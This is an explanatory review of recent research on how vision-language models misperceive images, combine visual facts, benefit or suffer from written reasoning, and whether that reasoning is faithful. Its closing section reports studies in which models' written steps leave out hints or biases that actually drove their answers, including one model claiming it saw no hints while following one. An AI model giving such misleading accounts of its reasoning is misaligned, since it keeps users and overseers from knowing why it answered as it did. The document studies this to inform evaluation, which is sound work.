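About 76% of all answers, and roughly nine in ten of the wrong ones, matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted from common knowledge. If the models had simply seen the stripes poorly, some would have answered two, five or six.

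However, poor vision and strong expectation can work together, as a standard rule of probability shows:

odds of four stripes after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

If a model starts out treating three stripes as 1,000 times more likely than four, and the picture favours four by 100 to 1, three is still ten times more likely. A clearer view that favoured four by 10,000 to 1 would reverse the answer. Models may not calculate this way, but the example shows that a weak visual signal can lead a model to give the answer it already expected.

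Two of the paper's checks help separate these causes. Changing the pictures' resolution made little difference, which suggests that lost detail was not the main problem. Blanking out the background, such as the rest of the shoe, raised accuracy by 21 points, nearly doubling it. The model can recognize the object from its background, so this result supports expectation as a cause, though a plain background also makes stripes easier to pick out.

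The expectation can also come from a pattern in the image rather than from general knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew new grids in which the number of dots per cell followed a pattern, then changed one cell. Models often gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. They might make the same mistake with a financial table in which one month's figure departs from the trend.

### ContraSense: pictures that contradict common sense

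In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) extended this approach with ContraSense, a benchmark of generated pictures of things such as a black banana or a burning ice cube. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models, scored 60.0%, and people scored 96.0%. GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on ordinary pictures made in the same way.

Each picture's score is the lowest of its results on six multiple-choice questions, so one mistake fails the whole picture. If mistakes were independent, a score of 60% would correspond to about 92% accuracy per question, and the human score to about 99%. GPT-4.1 was therefore right about most details of these strange pictures, but often wrong about at least one.

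The drop from 86% to 60% probably overstates the effect of expectation, because the questions for the two sets of pictures are slightly different. One question about the strange pictures is what is odd in them, and for the ordinary pictures it is replaced by a common-sense question about what something is for. The common-sense question is easy even without the picture. Models still answered it correctly more than 95% of the time when Lin and colleagues replaced the ordinary pictures with random noise.

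Some errors also had nothing to do with the pictures. GPT-4.1 chose the last of the five options only about 63% as often as it would have if it had favoured no position.

### How fixed the preference for expected answers is

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 would miss a fourth stripe. Evidence on newer models is less direct. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models a chart and a written report that supported different answers to the same question. They then made one harder to read by blurring the chart or corrupting letters in the report.

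All six open models moved away from a damaged chart more strongly than from a damaged report, as did GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. But when the picture and the text each contained an arithmetic problem, five of the six open models moved away more strongly from damaged text. How much these models rely on a picture therefore depends on the task and on how legible the picture is, so they have no fixed preference for words over pictures. The experiment compares a picture with text in the prompt, though, and models may weigh a picture differently against knowledge from training.

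Training data could help explain why models count poorly and fall back on familiar answers. People seldom write captions that state what anyone can see. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in a very large collection of web images, only 1.7% of captions give a count that the picture shows and 0.1% describe where things are relative to each other. For the mostly older open models studied, more data of the same kind did not fix the weakness, but collecting captions that deliberately include such details helped.

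### Reading every card and choosing the wrong ones

To test only how well models combine facts, researchers need pictures that the models can read almost perfectly. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) used grids of printed cards. Each card gives an item's cost, weight, value, colour and type, and lists the other items it is compatible with. From a grid of eight cards, the model has to choose three that stay within the cost and weight limits, include a required colour, satisfy a limit on types and are all compatible with each other. Only one of the 56 possible choices is valid, so choosing at random would succeed 1.8% of the time.

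Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, read all 8,000 cards correctly when shown them one at a time. When shown whole grids and asked the same questions, it got every fact right on 362 of the 400 eight-card grids. On those 362 grids, it chose a valid set only 5.8% of the time.

The low scores did not come from difficulty finding the right cards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger version, picked out the three target cards 97.5% of the time when the request described them, compared with 12.3% on the original task, where the request stated the limits instead.

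The image also accounted for only part of the errors made by Gemma-3-27B, one of the two largest models tested. It read every single card correctly but chose a valid set on just 19.8% of eight-card grids. When it received the facts as text, its score rose only to 33.5%.

Dai and colleagues then tested the model with and without the help of a program. In one version, the model wrote out the contents of every card and chose from its own list. In another, called Extract–Solve, a simple program tried every combination from the model's list and returned the valid one.

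| Model, eight cards | Chooses from the picture | Writes a list, then chooses | Writes a list, and a program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.8% | 5.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.8% | 10.5% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.0% | 10.3% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The last two columns use the same lists and differ only in whether the model or the program chooses. For three of the four models, the difference in results is very strong evidence that combining the facts was the weak point. The fourth, Gemma-3-4B, usually left cards out of its list, and no program could recover them. The program also received the limits in a form it could read directly, and in an office someone would have to supply them in that form.

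### How much of the gap was lack of working space?

The models in that table had to choose without writing out their reasoning. Most people would also struggle to check 56 combinations in their heads. In another test, on 195 grids, a newer small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 5.6% when it answered directly and 48.2% when it first worked through the cards in writing.

Most of the remaining 52% of responses probably failed because they lacked a readable final answer, not because their answer broke a rule, although Dai and colleagues take them as evidence that combining facts stays difficult even with written steps. Only 104 of the 195 responses contained a final answer in the required format, and 94 answers were valid. If all the valid answers were among those 104, the model was right on about 90% of the grids where it gave a readable answer. Those grids may have been easier than the rest, so 90%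 is probably too high for the whole set.

### What the models' internal states contain

A model that chooses wrongly might still have worked out part of the solution. To test this, Dai and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four models, recorded just before each model began to answer. One kind of classifier predicted whether a card belonged to the valid set. With eight cards, it ranked a card that belonged above one that did not about 69% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another kind predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and did little better than guessing, at 52% to 61%.

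The models' internal states therefore contained some information about the solution that their answers did not reliably reflect. That information may not have amounted to a full solution. A hint that a card is cheap and has the right colour would help the classifier, but a set of individually likely cards can still break the compatibility rule.

The researchers also tried to correct wrong answers by changing the model's internal states. They first turned one card outside the solution into a decoy that looked attractive but was still incompatible, and kept the cases where this changed a right answer to a wrong one. Then, while the model processed the grid with the decoy, they replaced its internal states at one layer with those from the original grid.

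With four cards, replacing the states at the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B restored a valid answer in 96% of cases. This is unsurprising, since it is almost the same as showing the model the original grid. Replacement at block 24 still restored 88% of answers, but at block 27 it restored only 3%. The model's choice of the decoy could therefore usually be reversed until late in the computation. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment cannot show where the mistake began.

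### Several cars, one colour

The card task is artificial, but a similar failure may occur with ordinary photos. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photos with several cars of different colours. They counted an answer as correct if it listed the possibilities or asked which car the user meant. When answering directly, the models gave a single colour at least 95.8% of the time.

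The researchers distinguish a perceptual failure, in which the model misses the relevant evidence, from a process failure, in which it has the evidence but doesn't use it in its answer. To separate the two, the researchers had the models list the visible cars before answering. GPT-5.4-mini still committed to one colour 55% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 10% of the time. According to the paper's summary, models that had listed the cars committed to one colour more than 95% of the time, but the results table gives that rate for direct answers.

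Most models did better with a fixed procedure in which they had to inspect marked objects, judge whether only one fitted the question and then decide. With this procedure, all five committed to a single answer on 12% or fewer of the ambiguous photos from the main set. Marking the objects without the procedure barely helped four of the five, so making the objects easier to see was not enough for them.

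The direct answers were less clearly mistakes. "The car" implies that the user has one car in mind, and a person might reasonably name the colour of the most prominent one. The result shows that models rarely point out an ambiguity unless the instructions ask them to. That could matter a great deal when someone asks for "the date" of a contract with two signature dates. But it is a different problem from choosing cards that exceed a budget.

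### The same wrong answer under two rules

Suppose a scanned price list shows a pump at £80, a valve at £60 and a filter at £30. A model must choose the pump and one other part for at most £120. The right choice is the filter, for a total of £110, but the model chooses the valve, for a total of £140.

The model may have misread £60 as £40, which would put the total exactly on the limit. It may have read £60 correctly but added wrongly or failed to apply the limit. Or it may have chosen the valve because pumps often come with valves. All three kinds of error produce the same answer, so a researcher has to ask follow-up questions to tell them apart. The label given to the error then depends on the researcher's rule for classifying it.

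| Model's reading of the valve's price | Same problem in words | Label from VRIQ's probes | Rule in the card study |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | Solved | Perception only | Left out |
| £40 | Failed | Both | Left out |
| £60 | Failed | Reasoning only | Combining failure |
| £60 | Solved | None of the three | Combining failure |

A correct reading in the follow-up does not show that the model read the price correctly the first time, because the follow-up is a separate run. A model might read £60 when it only has to find the price, but £40 when it is also comparing totals. Dai and colleagues make the same point about their own test.

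How each study selected its cases explains much of the apparent conflict between VRIQ's 1% and the card results. VRIQ examines failures on puzzles that are hard to see, and nearly all of those failures include a misreading. The card study uses clear print and keeps only the grids that a model reads perfectly, so few of the remaining errors can come from misreading. Differences between the models explain less, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B was in both studies. Only one of its 55 failures in VRIQ was due to reasoning alone, but it chose wrongly on 94% of the card grids it read perfectly.

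How to use a model therefore depends on which part of the task is hard. A faint engineering drawing is more like VRIQ's puzzles than a clean price list is, so the priority is checking what the model read from it. With the price list, it makes more sense to have the model extract the figures, then check that none are missing and apply the limits in a spreadsheet.

### Which models the evidence covers

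| Study | Test | Models behind the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Probes on failed puzzles | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
| Kanade and Ganu | Errors in correct answers | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
| Vo and colleagues | Altered familiar pictures | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | ContraSense | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two older Gemini models and four small open models |
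| Dai and colleagues | Choosing cards | Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters |
| Dai and colleagues | Ambiguous photos | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models |

Small open models may be a poor guide to the best ones, particularly on combining facts. Thinking models from 2025 could add up hundreds of numbers in writing, and the card task needs far fewer steps, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better on that task than Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The best models have also improved at abstract puzzles. The October revision of *VRIQ* reports that three leading models from 2026 averaged between 41% and 71%, while 17 others averaged 27%, close to guessing.

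The largest set of labelled failures for recent models on photos and videos comes from Humanity's Sixth Sense. Guo and colleagues assigned a main cause to 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They attributed 94% to misreading what a scene shows or missing what it implies, and 6% to drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts.

That split also depends on how reasoning is defined, since many people would count working out what a scene implies as reasoning. Misreading what is plainly visible accounts for 66% of the failures on still images but less than half on video, where 57% of the failures involve something the scene only implies.

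## Whether writing out the steps makes answers to visual questions more accurate

On the card puzzles, Qwen3-VL-8B did far better when it wrote out its reasoning about the cards before answering. Gains that large are unusual for questions about pictures, and in several studies writing out the steps lowered accuracy.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solved more arithmetic word problems when the prompt included worked examples with the steps written out, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues extended the technique to pictures in 2023, with a model that wrote an explanation based on the question and the image before answering. In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues found that written steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic tasks. That year Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks that people do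 worse when they deliberate, such as recognizing a face after describing it, and found that writing out the steps made models less accurate on some of them.

Later studies make different comparisons. Some prompt an ordinary model to think step by step, some switch a model's thinking mode on and off, and others compare a model trained to reason with the model it was built from.

### Puzzles that follow a rule

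The clearest gains come from *VisRes Bench*, whose puzzles are made of photographs and have four options each. Some ask which patch or picture completes a partly hidden photo. Others show a grid of nine photos with one missing, in which one property follows a rule, such as the number of objects rising by one across each row. The hardest grids combine several rules, such as one for colour and one for number.

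| Model | Hidden parts, thinking off → on | One rule, off → on | Several rules, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9% → 29.2% | 26.7% → 39.2% | 25.2% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2% → 28.2% | 24.1% → 37.2% | 23.5% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6% → 31.2% | 28.3% → 46.8% | 24.0% → 31.4% |

The paper reports that thinking helped every model at every level, though MiMo-VL gained nothing on puzzles with several rules. The gains on single-rule puzzles are large. But without thinking, these models scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall and the comparison could hardly have detected any harm. GPT-5 did better than guessing, but the researchers compared its high and low effort settings instead of turning reasoning off. High effort added one to three points.

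Broader tests show smaller effects. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* reports that asking GPT-4o to write out its steps raised its accuracy by only 1.1% on VisReason, a set of everyday puzzles. The steps helped with inductive and deductive puzzles, but they helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered accuracy, on tasks that involved spotting differences, judging three-dimensional space or counting. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that thinking mode raised scores by an average of 0.9 points across 12 open models, improving them on some tasks and lowering them on others.

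### Does the model lose track of the picture?

One explanation for the weak results is that a long chain of thought makes the model rely less on the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this by interrupting three open reasoning models partway through their reasoning and making them answer at once. Accuracy rose over the early steps, then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak, losing almost all of the earlier gain.

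The researchers had GPT-5 sort the errors of one model, Vision-R1. About 55% were perception errors and 33% were logic errors. They counted an error as recoverable if the model had the right answer at any earlier stopping point, and most of the perception errors were recoverable by this measure. They acknowledge that the measure is loose. On a question with four options, five independent guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time.

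Tian and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it computes the next one. On one randomly chosen geometry problem, the share of Vision-R1's attention that went to the image fell to almost nothing as the text grew. They call this visual forgetting. Some of the fall occurs simply because the image makes up a smaller share of the tokens as the text grows. If a model spread its attention equally over 256 visual tokens and a question of 100 tokens, the image would get 72% of it. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the image would get 11%.

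Changing what the model can look at is a better test of whether it forgets the image. When Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting a reminder such as "I have to look back" helped less. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to keep using the image. Their method, VAPO, inserts true and false claims about the image throughout the chain of thought and rewards the model for judging them correctly, as well as for its final answer. The trained model beat strong competitors by 2% to 4% on average. Practice at checking visual claims could produce this gain even if forgetting was not the original problem.

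### Answering from the written sentence instead of the picture

Writing out the steps lowers accuracy most consistently on questions about where things are. Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that chain-of-thought prompting consistently lowered accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, investigated why.

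Zhang asked eight open models 2,850 questions with two options each, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Writing out the steps significantly lowered accuracy in six models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it in one, by 2.5 points. Part of this loss came from one set of drawings in which the nearer shape was always larger, so a model could answer correctly by picking the larger shape. Without that set, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

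The length of the text did not cause the loss. When Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, placed in a separate turn, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering. Visual forgetting did not explain the loss either, because accuracy recovered by at most 0.8 points when the image was shown again after the reasoning. The reasoning was limited to 512 tokens, so forgetting could still matter in longer chains.

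The content of the text mattered. Suppose a photo shows a cat to the left of a lamp, and the model writes that the cat is on the left. Zhang kept the model's text but removed its conclusion, mirrored the photo and asked for the final answer again. A model that was using the photo should change its answer. On a scale where 100 means that the answer always follows the photo and 0 means that the photo makes no difference, seven open models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly and 3.4 when their own text was kept.

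If the answer follows the text, then written steps help only when the written statement is more accurate than a direct answer would have been:

change in accuracy ≈ accuracy of the written statement − accuracy of the direct answer

On one set of depth questions, Phi-3.5-Vision was right 76.4% of the time when it answered directly, but only 53.8% of its written statements about depth were true. The formula predicts that accuracy would drop by 22.6 points, and it dropped by 23.0. Across 13 combinations of model and benchmark, the formula's predictions were off by 1.3 points on average.

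A written statement can be less accurate than a direct answer because writing changes which visual cues the model relies on. Many of the open models, when answering directly, assumed that the lower object in a picture was closer. Writing weakened this tendency in all 13 models that Zhang tested for it. This improved accuracy on pictures where height was misleading, but some models also relied less on reliable cues, such as one shape covering part of another.

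Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which a model answered correctly without written steps but incorrectly with them. The cases came from seven models and three sets of overlapping shapes. In 57% of them, the model had written a false statement about the shapes' positions. In another 24%, the statement was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, usually because the question worded the relation the other way round. For example, a model might write that F is in front of K, then answer no to "Is K behind F?".

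Another 2,502 answers were wrong without written steps and right with them. Across about 19,800 answers, writing out the steps lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, but it changed whether the answer was right in 28% of cases. A small difference between two average scores can therefore hide a large difference in which questions a model gets right.

### Medical images

On medical questions, commercial models also lose accuracy when they write out the steps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, gave seven models five sets of questions about medical images, asking for either a brief answer (a word or phrase) or step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was lower with step-by-step reasoning for all seven, by between 1.4 points (Grok 4 Fast) and 14.3 points (Hulu-Med, a model built for medicine). Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.1% to 67.0%.

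The two prompts also differed in the answer format they requested. Some of the questions are open-ended, and asking for a single word or phrase may produce answers that match the answer key more closely. This difference cannot explain all of the results, because blurring the images hurt step-by-step answers more than direct ones, which suggests that the step-by-step answers depended more on what the model could make out in the images.

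Wu and colleagues then gave four models the coordinates of a box around the relevant region and an expert-level model's description of the image on one of the sets, SLAKE. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5% with written steps, and from 71.9% to 84.4% without them. For this model and two others, the help with perception removed the disadvantage of written steps but left no real advantage. The fourth, Hulu-Med, still did almost 11 points better without written steps. A description from a stronger model may contain the answer, so the improvement doesn't show how well these models would reason about details they had found for themselves.

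### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Thinking mode can also lower a score when the model runs out of space or starts repeating itself before it answers. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, studied this in small models on MathVision, a set of 3,040 mathematics problems with diagrams. Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, scored 40.1% with thinking and 44.2% without it. Only 64.5% of its chains of thought reached an answer, and 62.2% of those answers were right:

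0.645 × 0.622 = 40.1%

If a stricter limit let only 40% of the chains finish, and accuracy on those stayed at 62.2%, the overall score would drop to about 25%, but someone who saw only the finished answers would not notice the drop.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the model's main problem is failing to finish, not faulty deduction. But the problems it finishes are probably easier than the rest. When they raised the limit to 80,000 tokens, most of the unfinished chains reached an answer, but fewer than a quarter were right. Even if all of them had finished and a quarter had been right, the score would have been only about 49%.

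The pictures seem to contribute to the problem. The researchers compared versions of the same geometry problems and found that the 2B model left nearly twice as many reasoning chains unfinished when information was moved from the text into the diagram.

| Model | MathVision, direct | MathVision, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 44.2% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% |
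| InternVL3.5-1B | 16.6% | 20.2% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24.2% | 36.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 33.9% | 49.9% |

The direct answers in this study are concise solutions that still include written steps. Those of Qwen3.5-2B averaged 3,200 tokens across six benchmarks, so the results for Qwen3.5 compare long working with shorter working. InternVL3.5's direct answers were much shorter, at about 1,200 tokens or fewer, which may help explain why it gained so much more from thinking.

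The researchers' remedy, YOTO, starts with several direct answers and lets the model think only if those do not settle the question. A simple classifier monitors the chain of thought and stops it if it seems likely to fail, after which the model gives more direct answers. This raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy to 57.3%. Much of that gain comes from combining several answers, since a majority vote among eight direct answers scored 54.5%. The full method also used more than twice as many tokens as thinking did, although a version that used no more tokens than thinking still reached 53.0%.

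Stopping early can help for the same reason. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) trained a small detector to end the reasoning once the answer was ready. Average accuracy rose on two benchmarks, partly because the method produced answers from chains that would otherwise have ended without one. A gain from stopping early therefore does not always mean that longer reasoning makes a model worse at perceiving images.

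Larger models can reach their output limits while reasoning, too. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) switched off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on one set of puzzles because it used up the models' output limits and lowered their scores. They also tested four other models with reasoning on and off. On the picture puzzles, turning it off lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 18.6% to 9.3% and GLM 4.5V's from 12.8% to 1.4%, but changed the other two models' scores by about two points or less. With so few models, the average effect could be due to chance. On multiple-choice puzzles in text, all four did better without reasoning, by 17 to 43 points. With reasoning on, GLM 4.5V scored 3.5% on the text puzzles, far below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options, so it probably often failed to produce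 a usable answer.

### Pictures with irrelevant details

Real documents often contain information irrelevant to the question, and a model that reasons at length might be better at ignoring it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* with Distract-Bench, 506 questions taken mostly from mathematics and college-level benchmarks. An image generator added something true but irrelevant to each picture, and people checked that the correct answer had not changed.

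| Model | Original pictures | With distraction | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9% to 83.4% | 61.3% to 75.3% | 8.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, non-thinking (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning models lost more accuracy when the pictures were altered than the models they were compared with. Four of the six had been ahead on the original pictures, but only one, MMR1, was still ahead on the altered ones. The difference for a single pair can be small, such as about 14 questions for the Qwen3-VL pair. Five of the six also share a base model, so the six results are not fully independent.

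Weaker visual perception does not seem to be the reason. When Sun and colleagues added blur, noise and similar effects to the same 506 pictures, the reasoning models kept about as much of their accuracy as the base models did.

The models' written output suggests that the added distractions entered their reasoning. GPT-5 mentioned the distraction in 53% of its wrong answers but only 9% of its right ones. This does not prove that the distraction caused the errors, since a model may mention more of what is in the picture when a question is hard. Still, the reasoning models lost more accuracy, which is a reason to crop a page to the relevant table or drawing before asking about it.

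### Why written steps help in one study and hurt in another

Two of the studies appear to contradict each other about whether written steps help Qwen3-VL-8B. Wu and colleagues found that the steps improved the model's scores on five general benchmarks, including CV-Bench and BLINK. Zhang found that they lowered its scores by about three to five points on depth and position questions from those two benchmarks. Zhang tested only those types of question and stopped the reasoning at 512 tokens, while Wu and colleagues used the broader benchmarks and allowed 8,192 tokens. Either difference could explain the conflict.

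A model's accuracy without written steps explains more of the pattern. In Zhang's test of 1,600 questions about overlapping shapes, the results for larger models and models trained to reason show this.

| Model | Direct answer | Change with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3% | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 88.7% | −1.4 points (not significant) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 73.9% | +8.2 points |
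| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 73.9% | +5.7 points |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.2% | +11.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.7% | −5.6 points |

Writing out the steps tended to lower accuracy for models that could already judge the shapes well, and raised it for most of the weaker ones. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is an exception because its written statements were even less accurate than its direct answers. The same pattern appears on photographs. Written steps lowered accuracy by about seven points on BLINK's depth questions, where most of the models did well without them. They raised it by about nine points on questions about which object is higher up, where most were close to guessing. The pattern also fits the gains on VisRes Bench, where the open models started near chance.

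A model's size therefore does not by itself determine whether writing out the steps helps. Among the Qwen3.5 models, larger ones finish their reasoning more often, which removes one cause of failure. But Qwen3-VL-32B is a fairly large open model, and writing short steps still made it less accurate on a task it did almost perfectly without them.

Training can change how writing out the steps helps. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) measured vision, reasoning and the link between them separately. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers, mainly improved the reasoning and the link. Longer reasoning alone did not reliably improve vision, so a model trained this way may make better use of what it sees without seeing more accurately.

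Accuracy also depends on when the model consults the picture. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to mark points or boxes in the image as it reasoned, so that each step referred to a particular place. On two counting and four spatial benchmarks, it did better than both the original model and a version trained to reason in words alone. On the spatial benchmarks, it matched or beat the 27B model from the same family.

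### Do the best models have the same problem?

Most of the evidence that writing out the steps lowers accuracy comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Zhang also tested six leading commercial models on 576 deliberately difficult questions about overlapping shapes. Asking for visible steps changed their accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.9 points, and did not significantly lower it for any of them.

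That comparison is imperfect because commercial models often reason privately before giving a direct answer. In Zhang's tests they did so on 52% to 100% of direct questions, depending on the model and the test. GPT-6 Astra allows a better comparison because at its lowest effort setting it reasoned on only 29% of the difficult questions. It still did about as well as at high effort, so private reasoning seems to make little difference to its accuracy on this task. The closed models that lost accuracy on medical images in Wu's study were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4 Fast, all smaller or faster versions rather than their developers' strongest models.

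Zhang repeated the swapped-picture test on the commercial models, keeping each model's earlier written answer and changing which shape was in front.

| Model | Private reasoning before the final answer | How far the answer followed the new picture (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not reported | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | On nearly all questions | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On all questions | 74.0 |
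| HY4 | Switched off, with a few exceptions | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Switched off | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Switched off | 1.3 |

The three American models checked the picture again, while the three Chinese models mostly kept to their earlier text. The difference may come from the reasoning setting rather than the models, since Zhang had switched reasoning off for all three Chinese models. On an easier set, GPT-6 Astra followed the new picture on 59 pairs without private reasoning, so reasoning is not always necessary. If a user uploads a corrected drawing late in a conversation, a model with reasoning off could still answer from its description of the old one.

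Claude Opus 5.5 initially misjudged 17 of the 150 original pictures in this test, and a second look at those unchanged pictures did not reliably correct the errors. The model did well at noticing when a picture no longer matched a statement that had been true of the original.

The best models therefore seem to avoid the failure that Zhang found in small open models, at least on questions about overlapping shapes. There is less evidence that they avoid the other problems. Irrelevant details made GPT-5 less accurate, and no study here measured how often the strongest models of late 2026 leave their reasoning unfinished. More reasoning also does not make up for poor perception. Extra effort improved GPT-5.5's score on ActiveVision only slightly.

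## Whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer

An analyst may want written steps as an explanation even when they do not make the answer more accurate. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that built chains of thought (CoT) into their models or data also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the share was higher, at 16 of 42.

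Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect what determined the answer. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the steps are to a reader. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (Menzat, Süss and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Faithfulness and plausibility both differ from correctness, which concerns the answer itself.

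Suppose a chart shows that a company's revenue rose most in 2024, and the user pastes in an accompanying email that also names a year. In each of the four cases below, the model writes a clear comparison of the bars that leads to its answer, so every explanation is plausible.

| What determined the answer | What the steps contain | Answer | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bars, read correctly | The true heights | 2024 (right) | Yes |
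| The bars, with one misread | The misread height | 2023 (wrong) | Yes |
| The email, which names 2024 | The true heights | 2024 (right) | No |
| The email, which names 2022 by mistake | A false height for 2022 | 2022 (wrong) | No |

The second explanation is useful even though the answer is wrong, because a reader who checks the bars will find the mistake. The third matches the chart in every detail, but the model could get the next chart wrong if that email gives the wrong year. Steps can also be faithful but implausible, as when a model solves a puzzle with an odd rule and states that rule.

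### The hint experiment

Researchers cannot tell from the written steps alone what caused an answer, so they add a possible cause and test its effect. They ask the same question without and then with a cue that favours one option, such as "I think the answer is B". If the answer switches to that option much more often than ordinary variation between runs would explain, the cue is influencing the model. They then check whether the written steps mention the cue.

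Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the first option was the right answer to every worked example in the prompt. Cues like this shifted the models' answers, but the written steps did not mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason, using cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. These models also left out cues that had influenced them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from research on reasoning models in which a model wrote that it saw no hints while its answer followed one.

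Readers are more likely to see a hint mentioned if they can read the model's thinking and not only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. A reader would therefore have found the hint in about 88% of cases by reading the thinking, but in only about a third by reading the answer alone. Users of commercial models often cannot read the full thinking.

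### Cues inside the picture

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, put cues in images as well as text. They used 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. Each cue in the text had a counterpart in the picture:

| Cue in the text | Counterpart in the picture |
|---|---|
| A hint that names an answer | The same kind of hint printed on the image |
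| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

For each cue, the researchers compared accuracy when the cue favoured the right answer with accuracy when it favoured the wrong one. When a model's answer changed with the cue, they used GPT-4.1 to check whether the written steps gave the cue as a reason.

Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned cues in pictures less often than cues in text, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. According to Menzat and colleagues' summary of Chen's results on text, however, models trained with reinforcement learning were often less likely to mention the cue.

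Balasubramanian and colleagues also looked for influences they had not planted. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, the background affected their answers, and the models often gave it as a reason. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, the person's gender affected their answers. Many models mentioned gender in their steps, but none gave it as a reason. The researchers suggest that models mention an influence when it seems a reasonable basis for the answer. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the influences that would worry a reviewer most are the least likely to appear in the steps.

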